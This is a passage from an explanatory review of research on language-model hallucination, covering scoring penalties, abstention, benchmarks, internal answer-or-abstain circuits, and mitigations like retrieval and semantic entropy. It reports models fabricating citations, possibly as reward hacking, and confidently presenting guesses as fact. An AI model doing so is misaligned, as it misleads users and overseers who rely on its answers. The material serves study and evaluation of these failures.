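| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%. Its earlier score was lower because it had abstained, rather than because it had less knowledge. Any technique that makes a model more cautious can force a developer to choose between fewer errors and a higher accuracy score. In the same paper, a check that made four leading models abstain when two of their own answers disagreed reduced errors but also lowered accuracy.

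All this proves that guessing is the best way to take these tests, but not that the tests taught models to guess. Kalai and colleagues reason that developers use test scores to choose their data, designs and training methods, so they tend to keep whatever raises scores. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by training two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules to see whether one learns to guess more.

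In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve saved versions of open models, from before, during and after post-training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained versions but not in the three original pretrained ones. Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer on the surface features of citations, without labels showing whether they were real. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

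These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. However, Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including an instruction to supply sources they did not have. Naboulsi's verdict on whether rewards are the cause is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

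*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes a more basic objection that incentives cannot explain why a language model guesses, because the model can only generate text and never chooses between answering and abstaining. But "I don't know" is also text, and GPT-5-mini generated such replies far more often than o4-mini did. Rewards can matter if training changes how likely those words are, even if the model does not weigh up its options as a student would.

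### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues apply these theorems only to pretrained models and reject the common reading that language models will always hallucinate. Their counterexample is a program with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to everything outside its range.

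The program escapes Theorem 1 because it abstains far more often than the people who wrote the training data did, which makes its δ large. This is a narrow kind of miscalibration, and it need not make a model misleading about its own confidence. Post-training can also move real models away from calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

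Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier setting, any model that produces statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone cannot remove the problem for such a model. This may also help explain why Miao and Kearns could reduce hallucination by repeating examples, since a model that is overconfident about familiar facts produces fewer new statements.

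Das and Srivastava's theorem assumes that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for the birthdays of strangers but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can work out a sum it has never seen. The theorem therefore does not show that a model must be wrong whenever it infers something new.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the opposing view that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, which scoring makes worse. Much of the disagreement is about what the system has to do. A system that must answer every question will get some wrong, because it cannot find an answer to all of them. If it may abstain, it can avoid those errors, but only if it can tell which questions to decline, and it is of little use if it declines too many. The example of the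 database and calculator proves that a model without hallucinations is possible, but does not show how to build one that is as broadly useful as a chatbot.

### Signals to answer and signals to abstain

A model can abstain at the right times only if something inside it distinguishes questions it can answer from questions it can't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such signals in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, testing ten post-trained models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions from each of three collections. The unanswerable ones included questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that did not contain the answer, and questions that required several documents, one of which was missing.

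Before a model produces its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Subtracting the highest score among tokens that could begin a reply such as "I don't know" from the highest score among all other tokens gives a margin. A positive margin means that the model favors answering. In the study, the sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer in 97.6% of cases.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. It scored 0.811 on average at separating the two, where chance is 0.5, so the models contained information about whether they could answer. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, a share that ranged from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

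To find which of a model's components were responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one an adjustable gate. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first while pushing every gate open and then while pushing every gate shut. A component promoted answering if its gate stayed open despite the push to shut it, and promoted abstention if its gate stayed shut despite the push to open it. These components, which they call the commit-abstain circuit, made up about 5% of a typical model.

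A model processes text in a series of layers, and the components that promote answering tend to come earlier than those that promote abstention. By 60–70% of the way through the layers, every model tested had more than twice as many answering components as abstention components. The later signals to abstain were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer. When the researchers made the answering components ten times stronger, the models almost never abstained from a question they could have answered. But the models still answered some unanswerable questions even when the abstention components were made 1,000 times stronger.

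Removing the components that promote answering had the opposite of the expected effect: 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% flipped the other way. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components also help to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so calling them "answering" components simplifies what they do.

There is better evidence that the models fail to use information they have. A small classifier based on the circuit's activity was right about whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with about 69% for the sign of the margin. It also cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%, so it wasn't simply more cautious.

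This imbalance fits the argument about guessing, since training that rewards answers could produce a strong push to answer and a weak one to abstain. But all ten models had already had post-training, and the study did not compare them with their pretrained versions, so it cannot show where the imbalance came from.

### Wrong answers despite the right facts

The study of the circuit covers only questions that have no answer or whose answer is missing. Models also give wrong answers when they have all the facts they need, for instance when they misread a document or reason badly. Theorem 1 formally covers these errors, because the set E can include any kind of error, but it does not explain why a model would misjudge them. Kalai and colleagues list several further causes, including mistakes in the training data, questions unlike any in that data, and problems too hard for any computer to solve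 in a reasonable time.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure in which a familiar association overrides a fact that should decide the answer. For example, when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, many models recommend walking because people usually walk short distances, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

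Their main test had 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that broadly fitted both, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, saying that a physicist did *not* formulate special relativity would rule out Albert Einstein and leave Enrico Fermi. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts in two separate questions, to check whether the model had the knowledge it needed. In another version, they supplied profiles of both scientists. No model could search the web.

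| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Share of those errors with both separate questions right | Wrong, profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 60.66% | 0.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 36.26% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 55.10% | 3.38% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 45.31% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 78.08% | 0% |
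| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 80.43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 57.56% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 53.00% | 0% |

In six of the eight settings, the model had answered both separate questions correctly in more than half the errors. Errors where the model got both wrong never exceeded 5.5% of the total. Lack of knowledge therefore explains only part of the failure. More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rates deserve some caution because it helped write the questions.

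Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a mathematical model in which a language model gives the association that is more frequent in its training data. In their test, every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which contradicts the simplest version of this explanation, that models just pick the more famous scientist. GPT-5.2 with high thinking, for example, erred in 8.20% of those cases and 13.52% of the rest. The researchers suggest that narrower associations, such as the one between a person and a prize, are responsible, but they could not check this because they had no access to the models' training data.

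The test also made the models choose between two names, so it did not measure whether they would have abstained. Better scoring of abstentions might not prevent these errors, because models often make them with confidence. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between repeated answers, scored only 0.528 at detecting the errors in a small Llama model, barely better than chance.

Supplying the profiles removed nearly all the errors about scientists, but models can still make errors when the prompt contains the relevant information. The researchers also wrote 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash, each of which stated the deciding circumstance. In one, the user needs to tell a lighting operator about a spare cable while the operator is running cues during a live performance. The user should send a text over the headset system, but a model advised tapping the operator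 on the shoulder and speaking. Gemini got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

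## Measuring how often a system hallucinates

A model's hallucination rate depends on the task, the questions and the settings. The models that Hu and colleagues tested, for example, made far fewer errors when given the scientists' profiles. The rate also depends on how the evaluator counts questions that a model declines to answer, and this choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Setting up a test

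Suppose an energy advice service wants to choose between two models to answer homeowners' questions about heating grants. It should test both models on such questions in the same setup homeowners will use, including web search if the public version will have it.

The questions should have answers that someone can check, such as a grant's closing date, except for some that have no answer. These could ask for the closing date of a grant that never existed, to test whether the model makes one up. The service should write its own questions, because published ones may be in the models' training data.

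A grader then marks every reply as right, wrong or abstained and counts each group separately. Testers need to decide in advance how to grade near misses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) puts them in a fourth class, "partially correct", such as an answer of 25 when the question asked for one decimal place and the true figure is 24.8. Large tests usually use another language model as the grader, and a person should check a sample of its decisions.

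The service should ask each question several times, in new chats and in different wordings. It also needs many questions. If a model gets 8 out of 100 wrong, its true error rate on questions of that kind could plausibly be from 4% to 15%. Asking the same 100 questions ten times shows how consistent the answers are but does little to narrow that range.

Finally, the service should record the exact model version, the date and the settings, including the reasoning effort and any standing instructions. Models can change in the middle of a study. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, but before they ran the final tests, Google retired the model and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

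### What a wrong answer should cost

Suppose the service asks 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, while Model B abstains on 40.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 52 |
| Wrong | 40 | 8 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Score with no penalty (L = 0) | 60 | 52 |
| Score with L = 1 | 20 | 44 |
| Score with L = 3 | −60 | 28 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 40% | 8% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 40% | 13% |
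| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 17% |

Model A does best on accuracy, the usual measure, which rewards guessing. The traditional remedy, also used in school exams, is to deduct points for errors. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points.

The size of L determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. That is more than the 0 points for abstaining whenever p is above L/(1 + L). Calling this threshold t and solving for L gives

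L = t/(1 − t)

With L = 1, answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. With L = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with L = 9 it is 90%. An evaluator can set L by comparing the harm of a false answer with the benefit of a true one. If a false statement about a grant does three times as much harm as a true one does good, L should be 3, and Model A then scores worse than a model that never answers.

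Model A scores higher only if L is below 0.25, which would make an answer worth giving at little more than 20% confidence. Of two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but the same arithmetic with L = 1 gives o4-mini about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

People use "hallucination rate" for each of the measures in the last three rows of the table. Dividing wrong answers by all questions gives the chance that a user's next question gets a wrong answer. Dividing them by the questions attempted gives the chance that an answer the model gives is wrong. The third measure divides them by the questions the model didn't get right, including those on which it abstained. This shows the model's tendency to guess rather than abstain, and it can be high even for a very good model. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly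 on the other would have a rate of 100%.

### Telling the model the penalty

A test that deducts points for errors without warning is unfair, and its results are hard to interpret. A model that guesses may be overconfident, or its guessing may be a reasonable response to a test that doesn't mention a penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" questions, which include the scoring rule in the prompt, either as a penalty for errors or as equivalent credit for abstaining. For example, losing 3 points for an error creates the same incentive as earning 75% credit for "I don't know".

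They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. Stating a rule equivalent to L = 1 raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 points per 100 questions, Grok 4's from 2 to 22, Claude Opus 4.5's from 7 to 14 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 43 to 46. The models abstained more as the penalty rose in all but one of the cases tested. Even so, with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

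Open rubrics also remove the conflict between accuracy and caution, because a cautious model can guess freely when the stated penalty for errors is zero and hold back when it is high. Kalai and colleagues think that adding such rules to the tests developers already care about would do more good than creating another specialized test of hallucination.

They acknowledge a weakness, which is that ordinary users hardly ever state a confidence threshold. A homeowner who asks about a grant does not add that a wrong answer would do three times as much harm as a right one would do good. A model could do well when the prompt states a threshold and still present guesses as facts when it doesn't, so the energy advice service should test both ways. The three categories also leave no room for a useful reply such as "I would guess £5,000, but check".

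### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests recall of facts and willingness to abstain. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard for current models. The models have no web search and are told to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better.

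The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, equivalent to L = 1. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained from every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested in 2025. The separate "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, which is the last version in the table above.

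This definition has confused people. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* gives its hallucination rate as 86%, which applies only to the 43% of questions that the model did not get right. GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on about 37% of all questions, or roughly two false answers for every three correct ones. The article mistakenly divides 86% by 57% and concludes that the model produced 1.51 false answers for every correct one.

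| Model | Tested | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

The figures for Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader, are calculated from its accuracy and its main score of 67 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its hallucination rate is more than twice that of the much weaker Claude 4.5 Haiku, but it gave about half as many wrong answers because it answered many more questions correctly. The rate also compares models on different questions, since it is calculated only over those each model did not answer correctly. For a very knowledgeable model, these may be the most obscure in the set.

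GPT-6.2 Astra, second in accuracy, had a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). So when the two most accurate models don't know an answer, they still answer wrongly more often than they abstain. Some recent models have much lower rates. The lowest was 17% in April and is now 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate at 8%, a reminder that a model can get a low rate just by declining most questions.

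Comparisons between scores from before and after October 2026 are slightly imprecise because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the test that month. It removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. These changes lowered scores by 2 points on average, too little to explain the differences in the table.

The results also count toward a general ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of a model's overall score and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%. On those weights, Model B would earn 9.4 of the 15 possible points and Model A would earn 6, so abstention now helps a model on at least one leaderboard that developers advertise.

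### Things that do not exist

Unanswerable questions avoid the dispute over denominators, because the only right response is to abstain or point out the mistake in the question. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 names of things that do not exist, such as "levamisole dermatitis", "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real names. They kept only names that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A later web search suggested that 4.6% of the names in a sample might refer to real things, but removing those names did not change the findings.

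The phrasing of the question made a large difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the newest of the 23 models, wrongly accepted 6% of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but gave explanations for 42% when asked what they meant. Asking what a term means presupposes that it is real, as people's questions usually do. Testing a chatbot only with questions like "Does this grant exist?" will therefore probably underestimate how often it hallucinates.

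Bigger models weren't reliably better. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters explained 26% of the invented terms, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion explained 51%. Specialized training gave mixed results. MedGemma, a medical model, hallucinated on invented medical terms about half as often as the general model it came from (47% against 90%), but the legal model SaulLM hallucinated more often than its base model (90% against 64%).

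Models that abstained more often on invented names also tended to abstain more often on rare but real terms (a strong correlation of 0.78). The correlation with abstention on common terms was weak (0.31). This supports using invented names to estimate how a model handles obscure facts, which it is most likely to get wrong and for which it is hard to collect many checkable questions.

A model that always said "I don't know" would get a perfect score on a test with only unanswerable questions. Several of the small models that did best here also abstained more often on common, real terms. The energy advice service's test therefore needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, and should count how often the model abstains unnecessarily on real grants.

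A reply that abstains can still contain a hallucination. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such replies by hand and found false claims in 11. When asked about the "Delta Air train crash", for example, one Qwen model replied that no such event was well documented, then described an incident at Atlanta's airport that never happened. The automated grader recorded only whether a reply abstained, so it would have passed all 11.

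None of these rates apply directly to a chatbot with web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helps ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude abstain, probably because the search finds nothing. Searching may help less when a rare but real term brings up a few unhelpful pages.

### The same question every day

Tests of recall leave out much of what people ask chatbots about. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They assessed the answers for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

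Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claim behind some of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented out-of-date policies or figures as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases the answers were inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Twenty-two questions are too few for a precise error rate, but the exercise reveals the kinds of mistake a homeowner would meet, such as quoting last year's grant or giving Scottish rules to someone in Wales. It also reveals answers that change from one day to the next.

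In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several repeated the misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles about it. These errors count as wrong answers, but many may not be hallucinations in the sense used here, because a person made up the falsehood first.

### Right once and right every time

AA-Omniscience runs each question once. Jackson and colleagues justify this by noting that the overall score barely moved when they repeated the test ten times. But individual answers can change a lot even when the average is steady, because newly correct answers can offset new mistakes.

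*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, measures this kind of unreliability on simple tasks. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without tools, giving every question to each model six times.

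The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also used a stricter measure, the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four questions four times. Each model had tried every question six times. If it was right on c of those tries, the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all right is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to pick four things from n. One wrong answer in six lowers this chance to 5/15, or a third. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions. On this measure the top five averaged 86%.

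That drop is smaller than chance alone would produce. If a model had an independent 97% chance of success on every try, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The failures must therefore cluster on particular questions, so an organization can find the tasks on which a model is unreliable and avoid using it for them. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception tasks.

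These figures do not represent easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Individual volunteers got 91% of the original questions right, but each person answered a question only once, so nobody knows how they would have done on 16 tries. The exam also gives no credit for abstaining, so it measures reliability but not whether a model abstains when it should.

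### Disagreement over what the tests measure

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that much hallucination research has measured the wrong thing. They reviewed the papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Many of the rest counted confident falsehoods together with replies such as "I'm not sure, but maybe...", which show the reader that the system is unsure. Of 24 lead authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish between the two, and 4 said their own work had done so.

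Kim and colleagues re-examined 14 published methods on two models and found that those for detecting hallucinations responded more strongly to openly uncertain answers than to confident errors. A detector can therefore score well largely by flagging answers that already express uncertainty.

They also want evaluators to reword each question that a model gets wrong, without adding any hints. If some rewording produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", meaning that the model had the knowledge but did not use it. If none does, they call the error a "confabulation" and conclude that the model probably lacks the knowledge or cannot access it. About ten rewordings gave nearly the same labels as thirty.

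The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, since a better prompt may fix an illusion but is unlikely to supply a missing fact. However, a single right answer is enough for the test to count an error as an illusion, and the typical illusion was answered correctly in only 13% to 17% of rewordings. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, particularly where a question has few possible answers.

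A more serious problem is that each label applies to a question and all its rewordings together. If a model confidently gives a false answer to the original question, never answers correctly, and says "I don't know" to just one rewording, Kim and colleagues classify the case as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination, even though the person who asked the original question was misled. The formal definition also counts an honest "I don't know" to the original question as a hallucination if any rewording brings out the right answer. An evaluator can avoid both problems by grading only the first reply and using the rewordings to work out what went wrong.

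## Reducing and catching hallucinations

The energy advice service now knows how often its chosen model is wrong about heating grants. Before homeowners use the model, the service can train or instruct it to abstain, supply it with sources, compare its answers with each other, check its claims against sources, and pass doubtful questions to a person, roughly in that order. None of these measures catches every error, and most also hold back some right answers.

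### Training a model to abstain

Developers can train the model to say "I don't know", or leave it unchanged and train a second component that decides whether to show its answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), using Qwen3-14B, an open model, without web search. They penalized wrong answers so that answering was better than abstaining only above 65% confidence in one test and 85% in another.

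For the first approach they used reinforcement learning, in four variants. For the second, the original model answered 2,000 training questions four times each, and the researchers trained a "selector" to predict which of the 8,000 answers were right. The system then showed an answer only if the selector's estimate was above the threshold. They also tried a cheaper filter, which asks the original model whether its own answer is true and corrects the resulting probability using 500 other questions. These are the results on 2,000 new trivia questions, averaged over the two thresholds:

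| System | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, four variants | 27.5% to 46.3% | 22.1% to 31.0% |
| Filter using the model's own confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. Reinforcement learning made the model more cautious, but no variant was reliably better than another across three training runs. One difficulty is that this training compares several replies to the same question (eight here) and reinforces the ones that score above the rest. If all eight are answers, a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change and the training doesn't push the model toward abstaining.

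The selector is also quick to train. Three of them took 1.9 hours on one machine, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs, though each answer then needs an extra scoring step. The selector is less reliable on unfamiliar questions. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, the selector trained on trivia let through 9.5% of answers, and 43% of those were wrong. It would have scored better by never answering. The energy advice service would therefore need to train and calibrate a selector on questions about grants.

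These error rates are somewhat too high because the automatic grader accepted only answers whose wording was on its list. A reviewer checked 62 answers that the grader had marked wrong and found that 40 were right. Correcting those grades barely changed the selector's lead on trivia.

Other kinds of post-training can make confident errors more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 22,267 factual questions, before and after post-training. Wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95% rose from between 0.2% and 0.5% of questions to between 2.5% and 9.3%. Much of the overconfidence therefore comes from post-training, though the result doesn't show that accuracy tests cause it.

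Part of post-training widens the gap between the scores a model gives to replies that raters prefer and those they reject. Huang and colleagues capped that gap, more tightly where the model was unsure, and confident errors in Mistral-7B fell by up to 35.3% compared with the standard method. Only someone who controls the model's training can use this method.

### Getting a model to abstain without retraining

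An organization that rents its model can still change the prompt. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested a method in which the model first lists what it would need to know to answer the question. For a question about a grant, that might be the scheme's name, income limit and closing date. The model then rates its confidence in each item from 0 to 1. It answers if the average is at least 0.9 and otherwise abstains.

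In a test of eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, this method led to wrong answers on 8.9% of questions, compared with 13.1% when the models were prompted to reason and then answer. The models still answered 87.6% of the questions, but the method required three model calls instead of one.

The method also lost many right answers. In 69% of abstentions, the model had answered the same question correctly under the ordinary prompt. Out of every 100 questions, the method prevented about four wrong answers and gave up about eight right ones. Under penalty scoring, it's worth using only if a false answer does at least about twice as much harm as a true one does good.

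An average can also hide low confidence in the item that matters. Confidence scores of 1, 1 and 0.7 average 0.9, so the model would answer even if the 0.7 was for the closing date the homeowner asked about. Şenol tried two variants that give more weight to critical items, but their error rates were almost the same, at 9.2% and 8.9%.

Other methods change how a fixed model computes its answer, which requires access to its internals. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works on these methods and other measures that need no retraining. One such method, DoLa, compares the model's predictions at its last layer with those at an earlier layer and favors tokens that have gained probability in between. On open-ended questions about misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of a LLaMA model's answers that were both true and informative from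 31.7% to 49.1%, but the share that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The combined score rose because far more answers were informative, so that score alone doesn't show the increase in false answers.

Methods applied after training seem to do little about the most confident errors. Huang and colleagues tried five, including DoLa, cautious prompts and asking the model to correct itself. When they required each method to keep at least 97% of the right answers, none removed more than about 8% of the confident errors.

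### Supplying sources, and what retrieval leaves unsolved

Retrieval gives the model the missing fact, such as the amount of this year's grant. In one experiment in Huang's review, adding search results to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by 47 percentage points on questions that included recent and changing facts, under a strict standard that covered every claim in the answer. The benefit leveled off as the prompt grew. Going from one search result to five added 9.2 points, and going from ten to fifteen added 2.0. Each result also makes the prompt slower and more expensive to process.

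Retrieval can fail because the search finds the wrong pages, because a relevant page contains false information, or because the model misreads a correct page. For example, a page about last year's grant may match the homeowner's question perfectly. If the model copies the old amount, its answer will match the source but still be false. Methods that make a model rely more heavily on the supplied text would make this error more likely. A page may also contain false information because someone planted it.

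Experiments in the review suggest how the service can find out which step failed. It can paste a verified passage into the prompt. If that corrects the answer, the search step failed. If not, the service can move the passage to another position, since models sometimes overlook text in a long prompt. It can also substitute a plausible false passage to see whether the model would repeat anything it was given.

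Agreement between pages is weak protection against errors, because several may have copied the same article. Labeling each passage with its source makes such copying easier to notice, but in the one direct comparison Huang reports, labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another.

Citations are supposed to let the reader catch such mistakes, but a cited page can load and be on the right subject without supporting the sentence. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with web search, then fetched the cited pages. For GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but the cited pages supported only 48% of the claims. The best model on this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 77%.

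More searching made this worse. As the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed just as relevant. The researchers suspect that a model with too much material mixes up which information came from which page.

An unsupported claim may still be true, and the method was strict, since it applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage and counted uncertain cases as failures. Other tests give better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports that one in nine claims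 in the short summaries above Google's results lacked support in the cited sources. The figures vary with the task and the grading, but even the lowest error rates are too high for a homeowner to treat a citation as proof.

### Comparing a model's answers with each other

The next group of checks looks for disagreement. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. A model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained.

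| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Abstained, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The paper gives scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors, from which the shares of wrong answers and abstentions can be calculated. With the check, GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 7 fewer right ones. For all four models, the check was worth the lost right answers if a wrong answer did at least about half as much harm as a right one did good. This trade-off is much better than the one Şenol found, partly because these questions were harder and there were more errors to catch.

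The check needs three model calls instead of one. It also left between 9 and 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, presumably mostly because the model had made the same mistake twice. When the model was told in the prompt that abstaining would earn nothing, the researchers had it pick the better of its two answers instead, and accuracy rose by one or two points.

Two answers give only a yes or a no. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced in its current form, measures the amount of disagreement among a larger number, typically ten. A language model sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would share a group as answers to a question about France's capital. If p<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers in group i,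 the entropy is

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>

Suppose the service asks for a grant's closing date ten times. Five answers say March 31, three say April 30 and two say June 1. Then

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03

H is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, there is one group with a share of 1, and H = −1 × ln 1 = 0. If all ten differ, H is ln 10, or about 2.30. The service would choose a threshold and have the system abstain when H exceeds it.

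This version counts answers, while another weights them by the probabilities the model assigned and performs about equally well. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average at separating right answers from wrong ones (chance is 0.5). Entropy computed on the exact wording scored 0.691, because it treats a change of phrasing as a disagreement. Sorting by meaning can also go wrong. One model, asked when a television service was launched, answered "1998" on some tries and "1 October 1998" on others. The method put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

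### Why a stable falsehood passes

Semantic entropy is calculated only from the sizes of the groups, so it doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If the model gives the same wrong closing date ten times out of ten, the score is 0, just as it would be for the right date. This is the case whether the model learned the date from old pages or the search fetches it from a planted page each time.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one try to the next. They excluded errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from bad data.

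Models often give the same wrong answer when asked a question repeatedly. Huang and colleagues took questions that their post-trained models had answered confidently but wrongly, and asked for ten more answers to each. In 68.4% of cases, the model repeated the same false name or fact. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on questions about popular misconceptions.

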